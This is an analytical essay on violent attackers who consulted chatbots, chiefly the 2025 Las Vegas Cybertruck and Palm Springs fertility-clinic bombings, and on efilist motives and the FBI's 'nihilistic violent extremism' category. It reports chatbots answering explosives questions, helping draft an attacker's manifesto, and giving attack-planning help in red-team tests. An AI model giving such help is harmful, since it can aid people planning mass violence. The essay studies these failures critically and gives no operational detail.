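# Attackers who used chatbots, and nihilistic violent extremism as a source of motive

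## The Las Vegas explosion and what chatbots have given attackers

Few people have both the desire and the ability to commit a mass attack. AI chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer questions in ordinary language, may change this by giving the ability to people who lack it. The usual word for this is *uplift*, meaning how much more able a person is to do harm with an AI system than without it. AI companies try to prevent uplift with *safeguards*, the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a chatbot from helping with harm. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that leading developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

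If the ability to carry out attacks becomes easy to acquire, it matters a lot who has a motive and how far that motive goes. An *omnicidal motive* is the wish to kill all human beings. Someone may want to kill many people, or to see a society collapse, without having this motive. In 2025, two men who had asked chatbots about explosives set off vehicle bombs in the United States, one in Las Vegas in January and one at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May. That year the FBI also began using a new category, nihilistic violent extremism, for violence it attributes to hatred of society.

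### The explosion of 1 January 2025

At about 8:40 on New Year's morning Matthew Livelsberger drove a rented Tesla Cybertruck up to the doors of the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself, and at almost the same moment the truck exploded. The blast slightly injured seven bystanders and did next to no damage to the hotel. (The police department's own review, published that November, gives six injured according to Fox News and to The Black Vault, a website that archives government documents. Most accounts have seven.)

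Livelsberger, 37, was a master sergeant in the Green Berets, the Army's special forces, and was on leave from a posting in Germany. He had served since 2006, deployed twice to Afghanistan and won five Bronze Stars, as Copp, Durkin Richer and colleagues (2025) reported in *Army Green Beret Matthew Livelsberger died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound*.

Police described Livelsberger's use of ChatGPT at a briefing on 7 January 2025. He had questioned it on 27 December 2024, the day before he picked up the truck in Denver, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Police: Cybertruck driver used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas explosion* (2025). He asked about explosives, firearms and ammunition, and what he could lawfully buy along his route. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of generative AI a "game-changer" and knew of no earlier case on US soil of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device,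 MPR News reported in *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning*. At the same briefing, Kenny Cooper of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) said the explosion could have been much worse, given what the truck was carrying.

In notes on his phone, Livelsberger called the explosion a "wake-up call" and denied that it was terrorism. He wrote that Americans pay attention only to spectacle and violence. He also wrote that he had "no intent on taking out anyone but myself", and apologised to anyone who might get hurt. He was also miserable about the friends he had lost, the people he had killed and his ruined relationships. The day before he reached Las Vegas, he wrote in his journal that he was heading for the Grand Canyon and would make his act as public as he could. Police did not know why he changed course, but the earlier plan fits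 someone who wanted an audience more than victims.

The FBI took a similar view. Spencer Evans, who ran the bureau's Las Vegas office, said on 3 January that the explosion appeared to be "a tragic case of suicide" by a decorated veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder and other troubles, according to OPB's *The soldier who died in Cybertruck explosion wrote it was intended as a 'wakeup call'* (2025). The police review of November 2025 was harsher. It described a premeditated attack that could have caused mass casualties, according to the Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025), though the department did not call it terrorism. Fox News quotes counterterrorism investigators' view that the veteran sought to make "a very big, very public statement".

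These descriptions do not sit comfortably together. A man who is determined to hurt nobody else does not usually load a truck in such a way that it might kill a crowd and then park it at a hotel entrance. Perhaps he held back at the end, or perhaps the most dangerous part of the load simply failed to go off. Cooper said that investigators could not tell which. That leaves Livelsberger's own word as the main evidence for his harmless intentions, and his word is not worth a great deal: he wrote that he was drunk and high as he composed the notes, and he believed that people were following him. (Officials said that nobody had him under surveillance.)

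On 9 January 2025 the Department of Defense classified the manifesto that police had recovered from the attacker's phone, which ended the local investigation and local disclosure, as The Black Vault recounts. An email that he apparently sent to a retired Army intelligence officer has circulated since, with claims about secret aircraft and covered-up civilian deaths in Afghanistan. Nobody has confirmed whether it matches the classified text.

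The public record of Livelsberger's motive is incomplete, but it contains no hint of an omnicidal one. It does not fit the FBI's new category very well either, since that category describes people who hate society and want to bring it down. Livelsberger thought that the United States was "terminally ill and headed toward collapse", but he feared that collapse. He hoped for "a new chapter of health for our people" and urged his readers to rally around Donald Trump and Elon Musk.

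### What ChatGPT added

OpenAI replied on the day of the briefing. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company was saddened and that it designs its models to refuse harmful instructions. She said that in this case ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect in the Cybertruck explosion* (2025) includes the full statement.

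Outsiders could not easily check whether the answers were as innocuous as this suggests, because police had released Livelsberger's questions but not the replies, as Lazzaro (2025) pointed out in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*. *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) describes how a Review-Journal reporter put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered 21 in depth and refused one on grounds of usage policy, and the whole exercise took less than eight minutes. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on another day, so the test is only a guide to what Livelsberger saw, though a fairly good one. It shows that the safeguards of the time let nearly all of his questions through.

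Measuring uplift, though, means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot, and the second is harder to establish. In this case, it requires subtracting what Livelsberger could have found by ordinary search and what he already knew.

There is little dispute that Livelsberger could have found the same information with a search engine. The Verge judged that most search methods would have turned it up. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University, who studies how societies handle new technologies, told the Review-Journal that he saw nothing that Livelsberger could not have found elsewhere. Several of the questions were about what a person can legally buy, which an honest customer would also want to know. ChatGPT saved him the labour of going through a list of results and reading the pages, a difference that the philosopher David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University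 put down to speed and a better interface. Livelsberger had five days between his questions and the explosion, and he spent them driving across several states with a plan, so even if using a search engine had taken him an extra evening, that is unlikely to have stopped him.

Livelsberger's army career also suggests that ChatGPT added little to his abilities. Cooper said of the bomb, "The level of sophistication is not what we would expect" from someone with such military experience. If ChatGPT had helped much, one would expect a better device than his background would predict, but investigators found a worse one. Livelsberger may have kept it crude on purpose, or he may have relied on the chatbot where he should have relied on his training, in which case the chatbot made the device worse. What he knew about explosives is also partly a guess from his job, since Copp and colleagues list his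 deployments and medals but no particular schooling in explosives.

Using a chatbot probably saved the Las Vegas attacker some hours, and the evidence police have released does not support a larger estimate.

Some accounts have overstated the harm. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites the explosion as an example of the "mass casualty events" that chatbots have already helped cause, although the seven injuries were minor.

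### Why the experts disagreed

The chatbot seems to have contributed little, but specialists still argued about it, and some thought the concern was misplaced. "ChatGPT is a tool," said Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. She thought that anxiety about it distracted people from asking why Livelsberger did what he did. Her colleague Josh Richman did not see it as a major change either, since search engines had offered such information for decades and public libraries for a century before that (Johns, 2025, *Bay Area experts divided on Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect's use of artificial intelligence*).

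Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. She said the answers included things you would want a model to "just shut down". If OpenAI did not want its model to give out dangerous information and it did so anyway, she argued, that was bad in itself.

I do not think Maynard's and Pierson's positions conflict, and both may well be right. Maynard was talking about whether the chatbot made a difference to this attack, and Pierson about whether the safeguards work. Even if a safeguard's failure makes no difference to one attack, it reveals a weakness that matters if the same safeguard is used to block other dangerous information. Maynard said he would be worried if a chatbot had produced hard-to-get information about a biological weapon.

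Lazzaro offers a more general reason for concern, which is that difficulty is sometimes useful. The skill, time and tedium a task requires put people off, and a tool that requires only the ability to write a sentence removes this friction. The argument seems right, but its force depends on the person, because friction deters the impulsive and the unskilled. Livelsberger was neither, so his case cannot show whether chatbots give dangerous help to novices.

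Ahmed Banafa, a technology specialist at San Jose State University, said of how companies should handle such questions, "Either you block that information or you alert the authorities." McMahill did not defend the technology, but he doubted that Livelsberger's searches could have raised any flags. His doubt is understandable, because plenty of gun owners ask about ammunition and the law, and a company that reported each of them would overwhelm the police. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach was more troubled by liability. He said a crime like this one has accomplices, but they are either not human or are people whom the computer system shields from the law.

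### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

The problems of warning and liability came up again a year later in a much worse case. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring had picked up conversations about gun violence on the attacker's ChatGPT account, and the company had banned the account. Staff discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, but the company decided against it because it judged that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. It contacted the police only after the shooting. Families of victims have since sued OpenAI, arguing that it knew enough to give a warning.

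McMahill's doubt does not apply here, because the monitoring raised a flag and people at the company reviewed it. If anything failed, it was the step from reviewing the flag to calling the police. The difficulty of that step has little to do with AI. Most people who write about violence never commit any, and if the threshold for calling the police were low enough to include the Tumbler Ridge attacker, it would also include many novelists and unhappy teenagers. But a ban alone does little to stop someone who really intends violence, since it removes one account without changing the intention.

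### Plots since 2025

Other attackers have used chatbots for quite different purposes. In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy in Finland stabbed three female classmates after spending months working with a chatbot on a manifesto and a plan of attack, according to ASIS International, which cites an analysis by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology. A knife attack requires no technical instruction, so any help the chatbot gave was in drafting and redrafting. For that kind of help, the chatbot may be better compared with a human accomplice than with a search engine, which cannot edit a manifesto. The boy would have had to find an accomplice, who might have talked him out of the attack or told somebody about it.

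The most systematic attempt to collect such cases comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (October 2026), by the ICCT's Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, examines violent plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 in which the plotters used generative AI to prepare attacks. It leaves out the much larger volume of AI-made propaganda. The paper mentions "at least eleven" plots that the institute identified but twelve that it analysed, so the total is best given as about a dozen.

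These cases are enough to show that Las Vegas was not an isolated case, but they are less useful for judging uplift. The ICCT picked them because a chatbot was involved, so there is no comparison group of plots without one, and the selection alone gives no way to tell how many of the dozen would have gone ahead regardless. The number of cases will also rise simply because people, including those planning attacks, are moving their questions from search engines to chatbots, and investigators who seize a phone will find the logs. In a recent example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager used AI in the potential planning, but the details have not been made public.

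Better evidence that chatbots can be useful to violent people comes from outside the ICCT's two regions. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. They told her that the group used chatbots a lot, including to improve its weapons and tactics. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich describes AI as part of Boko Haram's combat and day-to-day operations. The ICCT adds that jihadist groups now give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI.

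These are experienced fighters with their own teachers, and they apparently still found the chatbots useful, which counts against the idea that only novices stand to gain. But the evidence comes from former members' recollections, and their enthusiasm doesn't show how much the chatbots helped. The Decoder retells one episode in which a faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its men could clear trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Juelich judges that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", though some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons.

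### What the tests measure

Several organisations have tested chatbots directly. Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported monitoring group, sent more than 2,300 requests modelled on real terrorist uses to 27 AI models and got "genuinely usable" information from 32% of the requests, according to DW. (The ICCT describes this as a third of the *models*, which would be a different finding, but DW's figure is more specific.) The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning group, found that most of the chatbots it tested would give guidance on weapons, tactics and the choice of targets. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that its investigators had obtained detailed help with planning attacks from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, according to *AI chatbots provide chilling plans to plot mass-casualty terror attacks*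 (Blair, 2026).

Nearly two years after the Review-Journal got its 21 answers, the leading companies' safeguards still failed to stop a determined questioner at least some of the time. This vindicates Pierson's complaint but does not settle Maynard's, because the results are counts of what the chatbots gave out and do not show what the same investigators could have found in an afternoon with a search engine. Measuring uplift would require giving the same task to two groups of people, one with a chatbot and one without, and seeing how much further the first group got.

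Until there is more evidence of that sort for ordinary attacks, the modest view of Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, seems about right: AI will not transform terrorism overnight, and is more likely to lower the barriers to several things terrorists do, including planning. Lower barriers matter most for people with a strong motive and few skills, and Livelsberger, with nineteen years in the Army, was close to the opposite.

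## The Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing

Guy Edward Bartkus, who bombed the Palm Springs clinic, had a far more extreme aim than Livelsberger. He wrote that he wanted all life on the planet to end. He had also asked a chatbot about explosives. His case only partly matches what people fear most about AI and terrorism, which is that someone who wants everyone dead will find a capable assistant.

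### The attack of 17 May 2025

Shortly before eleven on a Saturday morning, a car bomb exploded behind American Reproductive Centers, a Palm Springs clinic that offers in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and other fertility treatments. The clinic was closed. Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms, died in the blast. Four bystanders went to hospital and later went home, according to the Long Beach Post's *Washington man allegedly motivated by anti-life ideology charged*.

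The explosion wrecked the clinic, damaged buildings several blocks away and scattered debris across 250 yards. The Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025) quotes the FBI calling it "probably the largest bombing scene that we've had in Southern California". The damage cost millions of dollars. NBC Palm Springs' *Palm Springs IVF Clinic Owner Reflects on Forgiveness* (2026) reports that the owner, Maher Abdallah, offered within days to pay for Bartkus's funeral because he saw the bomber's father as another victim.

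The clinic lost no embryos because it stored them elsewhere. It continued treating patients at a nearby hospital and broke ground on its new building in May 2026, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Palm Springs IVF Clinic Begins Rebuild One Year After Bombing* (2026).

Bartkus tried to livestream the attack. Investigators recovered the phone he had set up to film it and found a picture on it, labeled "Promortalism", of the car outside the clinic. He also left a website and a half-hour audio recording explaining himself. The FBI had not come across him before, according to OPB's *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* (2025).

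### The case against Daniel Park

Less than three weeks after the bombing, federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park, 32, of Kent, near Seattle, with providing material support to terrorists. Park and Bartkus had met in online antinatalist forums, according to Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*. Prosecutors alleged that Park shipped Bartkus a large quantity of an explosive precursor in January 2025 and paid for another shipment days before the bombing. In between, he stayed at Bartkus's house from 25 January to 8 February, where they spent time "running experiments" in the garage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*.

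Park flew to Europe four days after the attack. Polish authorities detained him on 30 May and deported him, and US agents arrested him at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York on 3 June. The material-support charge carried up to 15 years in prison. By the time he reached a Los Angeles jail on 13 June, he was under indictment for a different offence, malicious destruction of property, according to the Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide* (2025).

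Park died on 24 June. Reuters' *Suspect in California fertility clinic bombing took own life at jail* reports that the medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. No jury heard the case, so the allegations against him remain unproven.

Some of them would probably have been easy to prove, since parcels and online purchases leave records. Others looked harder to prove. According to the complaint, tests at the scene could not conclusively establish that the bomb contained the chemical Park had supplied. It is also unclear how much Park knew about the target. The US Attorney, Bill Essayli, spoke of why "they targeted this fertility clinic", but the Justice Department's summary of the affidavit contains no evidence that Park knew which building Bartkus had in mind. In March 2025, a month after the stay in Twentynine Palms, Park posted in an antinatalist forum that he wanted to find like-minded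 people around Washington and "start some protests". Nobody replied publicly. The post would have been useful to his defence, although it does not rule out that he was also planning a bombing.

### What the court papers say about the chatbot

The Justice Department's summary has only one sentence on the AI evidence. It cites records from "an AI chat application" that show Bartkus researching how to make powerful explosions three days before Park arrived, which would put the research on 22 January. Ding and colleagues, citing the complaint, add that the discussion centred on getting the most powerful blast. The bombing came almost four months later.

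Bartkus used the chatbot, though several accounts differ. Fox News' *Large explosion occurs outside Palm Springs fertility clinic* attributes the queries to Park. The headline of CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) attributes them to both men, but its text mentions only Bartkus's records. The AI Incident Database's *Daniel Park*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, also attributes them to both. The Justice Department's account, which names Bartkus, is more reliable because it summarises the affidavit directly.

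Officials did not name the chatbot, CNBC reported, and the AI Incident Database still lists it as unnamed. Its role is therefore much harder to assess than in the Las Vegas case, where a reporter could repeat the questions. Outsiders do not know which system to test or whether its safeguards were triggered.

The other difficulty is that Bartkus had plenty of help apart from the chatbot. Park began buying the chemical in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he did not get the idea from ChatGPT. Bartkus was a longtime rocket builder, and law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that he was skilled at assembling explosive devices. *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube* (Looft, Margolin and Kofsky, 2025) reports that he appears to have posted videos of his own homemade explosives. He and Park then spent two weeks experimenting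 together in a garage, which could have shown them what worked regardless of what a chatbot had told them.

Still, Palm Springs is a better candidate for uplift than Las Vegas. Unlike Livelsberger, Bartkus and Park had no reported military training, and Akil Davis, the head of the FBI's Los Angeles office, was worried that two men whom no agency was tracking "could on their own put together such a destructive device". Bartkus had asked the chatbot about power, and the bomb was powerful. But a practised hobbyist whose partner had spent years stockpiling materials might well have managed the same without the chatbot. The public evidence doesn't show how much the chatbot, the partner and the practice each contributed.

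### Antinatalism, promortalism and efilism

Antinatalism is the view that bringing new people into existence is wrong. Its best-known defender, the South African philosopher David Benatar, argues from an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. For someone who never exists, the absence of pain is good even though nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is there to miss it. Benatar concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no drawback, so coming into existence is always a harm.

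This argument does not justify killing anyone. The claim that missing pleasures do not matter applies only when nobody exists to miss them, and a living person can lose a great deal by dying. Benatar therefore separates whether a life is worth starting from whether it is worth continuing. Antinatalists also often complain that nobody consents to being born, as Bartkus did: "Nobody got my consent to bring me here." Anyone who takes that complaint seriously has a strong reason not to kill people without their consent, and the four bystanders in Palm Springs had not consented to the attack.

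Promortalism goes further and holds that it is better to be dead than to go on living, so it rejects Benatar's distinction between starting a life and continuing one. Writers disagree about whether promortalists also believe that one may impose death on others. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, describes a view that permits or even promotes suicide but opposes harming others. Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, describes people who think sentient beings should die sooner "whether voluntarily or involuntarily". The word is rare enough that both may be right about different people who use it.

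Efilism, named for "life" spelled backwards, developed online in the late 2000s around a handful of YouTubers. It extends the antinatalist's concern from humans to everything that can suffer. Efilists believe all sentient life should end, so they don't think it is enough for humans to stop having children, since wild animals would continue to breed and suffer. Because this goal includes human extinction, efilism is closer to an omnicidal motive than antinatalism is, though an efilist may hope for the end of life without being willing to kill for it.

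Efilism differs from nihilism in the philosophical sense. Nihilists think that nothing matters morally, whereas efilists think that suffering matters so much that nothing else can compensate for it. Baumgartner makes this point, drawing on the Canadian extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino. The FBI nevertheless referred to Bartkus's "nihilistic ideations" the day after the bombing, and commentators soon linked the attack to nihilistic violent extremism.

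In his manifesto, Bartkus calls himself a promortalist and calls efilism "the truth", and in the recording he says he is "anti-life". Pozzoli concludes that Bartkus used promortalism and efilism interchangeably and that his beliefs were efilist. The manifesto supports this, since in it he wants all life to end, which is the goal of efilism and goes beyond what promortalism requires.

The Justice Department attributed the attack to "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which it explained as the belief that people should not be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. This explanation merges two views and leaves out efilism, including the most extreme thing Bartkus said he wanted. "Anti-pro-life" is also misleading, because in American politics it suggests a supporter of abortion rights. The Intercept's *What is "Efilism," the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology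 of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) points out that the clinic did not perform abortions. Bartkus meant the term literally, and called IVF the epitome of pro-life ideology because it creates more life.

### The end of all life and one empty building

Bartkus wrote of "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life", but he attacked a single clinic on a day when it was closed. Destroying the building would have forced some patients to wait or travel for treatment, but it would not have measurably changed the number of living things on Earth.

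His manifesto partly explains the mismatch. He wrote that the "end goal" was for efilism to win, and that the sterilising could begin only after that. So he expected to persuade people first, and the bombing was part of that effort. In the recording he said that he wanted "to get people's attention", and he spent much of it complaining that social media companies censored efilist material. A bombing meant as publicity needs a target that people will understand, but the building can be empty.

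However, bombing a fertility clinic would persuade very few people that humanity should die out, and there is no sign that Bartkus had thought about how his website would lead to the end of life on Earth. His stated aim may have influenced what he attacked and how he described it without guiding him in any more practical way.

It is also unclear how he felt about killing bystanders. He acknowledged that he was "causing destruction and possibly death", which suggests that he accepted the risk of killing people rather than hoped to kill them. He also wrote that death should preferably be peaceful. But a bomb that can damage buildings several blocks away can kill people who have nothing to do with the clinic. Investigators have not said whether he chose a Saturday to spare the staff. If he did, he was trying to limit deaths while arguing for everyone's.

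### Why he did it

Baumgartner describes the bombing as Bartkus's final protest against his own existence. The choice of a fertility clinic supports this reading, as does the recording, in which Bartkus sums up his reasons as "I'm angry that I exist". That complaint is personal, although his doctrine is about the suffering of all sentient creatures.

Suicide also appears to have been part of the motive. Shortly after Park's arrest, investigators had not said whether Bartkus meant to die, but the banner on his website advertised a recording of "my suicide & bombing of an IVF clinic", which leaves little doubt that he did. He wrote that he had borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable relationships and impulsiveness, and he had long struggled with suicidal thoughts. He also wrote that the death of his closest friend, a woman who shared many of his views, had finally driven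 him to act, according to The New Republic's *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing*.

That friend died in April 2025. Bartkus had asked the chatbot his questions in January, and his experiments with Park were over by early February. Grief may explain why he acted in May, and perhaps why he decided to die, but he was already working on explosives before the friend died. The New Republic looks for wider causes in debt, isolation and political disillusionment among young Americans. Those conditions affect many millions of people, almost none of whom have bombed anything, so they do little to explain why Bartkus did.

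Pozzoli puts more weight on imitation. Bartkus's website had a question-and-answer section like the one in the manifesto of the gunman who attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, and his attempt to broadcast the attack also followed that gunman's example. His reading list included transcripts of videos attributed to Adam Lanza, who murdered 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012. In one, the speaker disagrees with efilists on several points but supports them out of hatred for life. In Pozzoli's account, Bartkus wanted a predecessor, and because efilism had no terrorists, he adopted Lanza as one and presented himself as the successor.

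The borrowings convincingly explain how Bartkus staged the attack, but they explain his choice of target less well. Lanza and the Christchurch gunman set out to kill as many people as they could reach, whereas Bartkus drove to a closed building. His beliefs seem to explain that choice better than a wish to die or be famous does, because a fertility clinic is an obvious target for someone who thinks creating life is the worst thing people do. He knew the efilist influencers and their arguments well, and had compiled a reading list for newcomers. His conviction was probably sincere, but he also wanted to die, and it is hard to say whether he would have acted on it otherwise.

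### How other efilists responded

The best-known figure in efilism, a YouTuber who goes by "inmendham", denounced the attack in a video posted the next day. Bartkus had recommended his videos. The Intercept quotes inmendham blaming lonely and despondent people with little invested in their own existence, and saying "those are dangerous people". He may be right to attribute the danger to the bomber's state of mind, but a doctrine that life is not worth having is likely to attract people in that state.

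The main efilist forum on Reddit, r/efilism, had rules against violent speech. Pozzoli suspects that its moderators were partly trying to comply with Reddit's rules, and notes that several prominent efilists had excused or played down violence and some had openly advocated it. So inmendham's denunciation does not represent the whole movement. Reddit banned the forum after the bombing, citing its policies on self-harm. The attack was intended to bring efilism to a wider public, but it led to the loss of one of the movement's main meeting places.

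Davis said in June 2025 that the antinatalist movement had existed for at least ten years and that the bombing was the first violence the FBI had seen from it. The Reddit forum alone had more than 10,000 members.

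## The FBI category of nihilistic violent extremism

Two months before the Palm Springs bombing, federal prosecutors and the FBI began to describe some suspects as nihilistic violent extremists, or NVEs. Bartkus fits the definition rather badly, though he sounds like an obvious example. Most people in the category have done something very different from bombing a building.

### The definition, clause by clause

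*Why Meaningless Matters to the FBI*, an issue of Court Watch, a newsletter about court filings, gives the FBI's definition of nihilistic violent extremists (NVEs). They are people who commit crimes, in the United States or abroad, "in furtherance of political, social, or religious goals". Those goals must "derive primarily from a hatred of society at large" and from a wish to make society collapse by spreading "indiscriminate chaos, destruction, and social instability".

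Any crime satisfies the opening clause of the NVE definition. This is odd, because officials treat NVE as a subset of domestic violent extremism, and the definition of that wider category requires "unlawful acts of force or violence dangerous to human life" (quoted in Clifford, 2026, *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*). A man who collects images of child abuse at home commits a serious crime, but not one of that kind, so he could meet the NVE definition without meeting the wider one.

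The clause about goals separates extremism from ordinary crime, but it is hard to apply to someone with no political aims. A blackmailer who wants to impress his friends has a social goal in the everyday sense, but if that were enough, a lot of teenage vandalism would also meet the clause.

Investigators have to rank motives, because the hatred clause requires the goals to come "primarily" from hatred of society at large. Suppose a man hates American society because he thinks Jews control it. Whether his primary motive is hatred of society or hatred of Jews depends partly on how investigators describe it, and that description determines which category they put him in.

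The clause about collapse does not specify what the person wants to happen afterwards. It can therefore apply both to a neo-Nazi who wants to build a white state after the collapse and to someone who wants only the collapse itself.

### Nikita Casap and the first uses

Court Watch found the term in a sentencing memo that a Florida prosecutor filed on 12 March 2025. A court sentenced the defendant, Jack Rocker, 19, to 84 months in prison for possessing child sexual abuse material, according to the Justice Department's *Member of ‘764’ Network Sentenced for Possession of Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Five days after the memo, an FBI agent used the term in a warrant to search the devices of Nikita Casap, a 17-year-old from Waukesha, Wisconsin. Accounts of the term often begin with Casap. Jacob Ware, a terrorism scholar who teaches at Georgetown University, dates it to Casap's case in a podcast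 discussion, Beck, Hughes and Ware (2026), *I’m angry that I exist*.

Casap shot his mother and stepfather at home in February 2025, lived with their bodies for two weeks and then fled with $14,000 in cash. Police stopped him in Kansas. Investigators said he had killed them to get the money and freedom for a plan to assassinate Donald Trump and bring down the government. AP reported that he had already sent $8,700 to people online who promised him equipment but were swindling him. He pleaded guilty to both murders in January 2026. A judge sentenced him to life without parole on 5 March, according to Court TV's *Judge shows no mercy for Nikita Casap at sentencing for parents’ murders* (2026).

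Parts of the definition fit Casap. He wrote of wanting to "Accelerate the Collapse", and he told agents that he would not have cared how many people around Trump got hurt. But according to a document on his phone, which Sherman (2025) reported on for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, his purpose was to "save the white race" from "Jewish controlled" politicians, a goal with intended beneficiaries. He had been in contact with neo-Nazi networks, and the FBI already had a category for such people, racially or ethnically motivated violent extremism. Ware, in Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism*, thought that Casap probably belonged in that category.

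Casap also planned to escape to Ukraine, and he asked a contact whether he could "live a normal life" there even if people found out what he had done. At his sentencing he said he had thought he was part of a revolution. He wanted to bring down one government and expected life elsewhere to continue much as before, which is hard to reconcile with hatred of society at large. No court had to decide whether the label fit him, because he pleaded guilty to murder under state law, where it makes no difference.

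### 764 and the networks around it

Rocker is a more typical case than Casap. He belonged to 764, a decentralised online network that coerces minors into self-harm and sexual exploitation. According to *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents*, a brief from the Polarization and Extremism Research and Innovation Lab (PERIL), Bradley Cadenhead founded 764 on the chat platform Discord in January 2021, after spending time in an online community devoted to violent videos.

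Members look for lonely or troubled children on social media and gaming platforms and befriend them. They then blackmail the children with secrets or images, and use whatever a child does under threat as further blackmail. Most victims are between 10 and 17. Seamus Hughes, a researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, explained on the podcast that members collect recordings of the abuse in "lore books", which they use to gain admission to higher levels of the network. Just Security's *How the DOJ is Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism as Domestic Terrorism* describes an Arizona case in which prosecutors accuse Baron Martin, 21, of abusing at least nine people, eight of them minors.

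764 is part of a wider collection of online groups called the Com, short for "the Community", whose members also engage in hacking, extortion and hoax emergency calls. The FBI also classes other groups as NVE, including No Lives Matter and Maniacs Murder Cult, which draw on neo-Nazi and occult ideas. The "true crime community" here means the fringe that idolises mass killers within a large and mostly harmless fandom. It is much more closely tied to attacks than 764 is. Of the 47 incidents that PERIL had linked to it by August 2026, 16 were completed attacks and 19 were failed or foiled plots. Among the 120 incidents linked to gore videos, most of them involving 764, the most common crime was child exploitation.

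The category's boundaries have moved since March 2025. Hughes said that officials might at first have used the term for someone who tried to burn down a Tesla dealership, but now largely mean 764, the Com or the true crime community. Argentino, in *Beyond the Headlines*, says that equating NVE with 764 or the Com misuses the term. The FBI has not been entirely consistent about whether cases from these networks count as NVE. A spokesman described 764 cases as a subset of NVE, according to The Daily Wire's *FBI Sees Dramatic Increase in Arrests of Nihilistic Violent Extremism Individuals*. But in February 2026 the bureau's Boston office cautioned that some members of these networks act for sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging, and that investigators judge each case separately, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

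Canada has listed 764 as a terrorist entity. The United States has no equivalent listing, which limits the charges available to prosecutors, according to *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025). The paper is from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska where Hughes works.

### What the figures count

Officials and researchers have given several numbers for the size of the problem, and they do not all count the same thing.

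| Date | Number | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,700 | Domestic terrorism investigations of every kind | Sherman |
| December 2025 | More than 350 | Investigations tied to 764 and other NVE groups | NCITE |
| March 2026 | About 425 | Active NVE investigations, as Hughes recalled the figure | Beck and colleagues |
| November 2026 | More than 1,474 | Pending NVE cases | IANS |

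FBI director Kash Patel told the Senate that "a large chunk" of the 1,700 investigations concerned nihilistic violent extremism (NVE), but he did not say how large, so it is wrong to quote 1,700 as the number of NVE cases.

The latest figure comes from Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, who also told a House committee that NVE cases had risen by about 85 per cent in 2026. If he meant pending cases, the year began with roughly 800 (1,474 divided by 1.85). But the figure for December 2025 was 350, and a rise from 350 to 1,474 would be fourfold. The 350 may have covered only cases linked to a named group, or the 85 per cent may refer to newly opened cases. A starting point of 800 would at least agree with Patel's "large chunk". The numbers have clearly gone up, but the four figures are too inconsistent to give a growth rate.

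The number of FBI investigations does not measure attacks. The FBI opens investigations on suspicion, which in this category often concerns blackmail or abuse images. The number also depends on how many agents work on such cases, and the FBI has set up a dedicated unit. Hughes thinks cases really are increasing, but he attributes some of the rise to an administration that is hesitant to say "domestic terrorism" and is still working out its terms.

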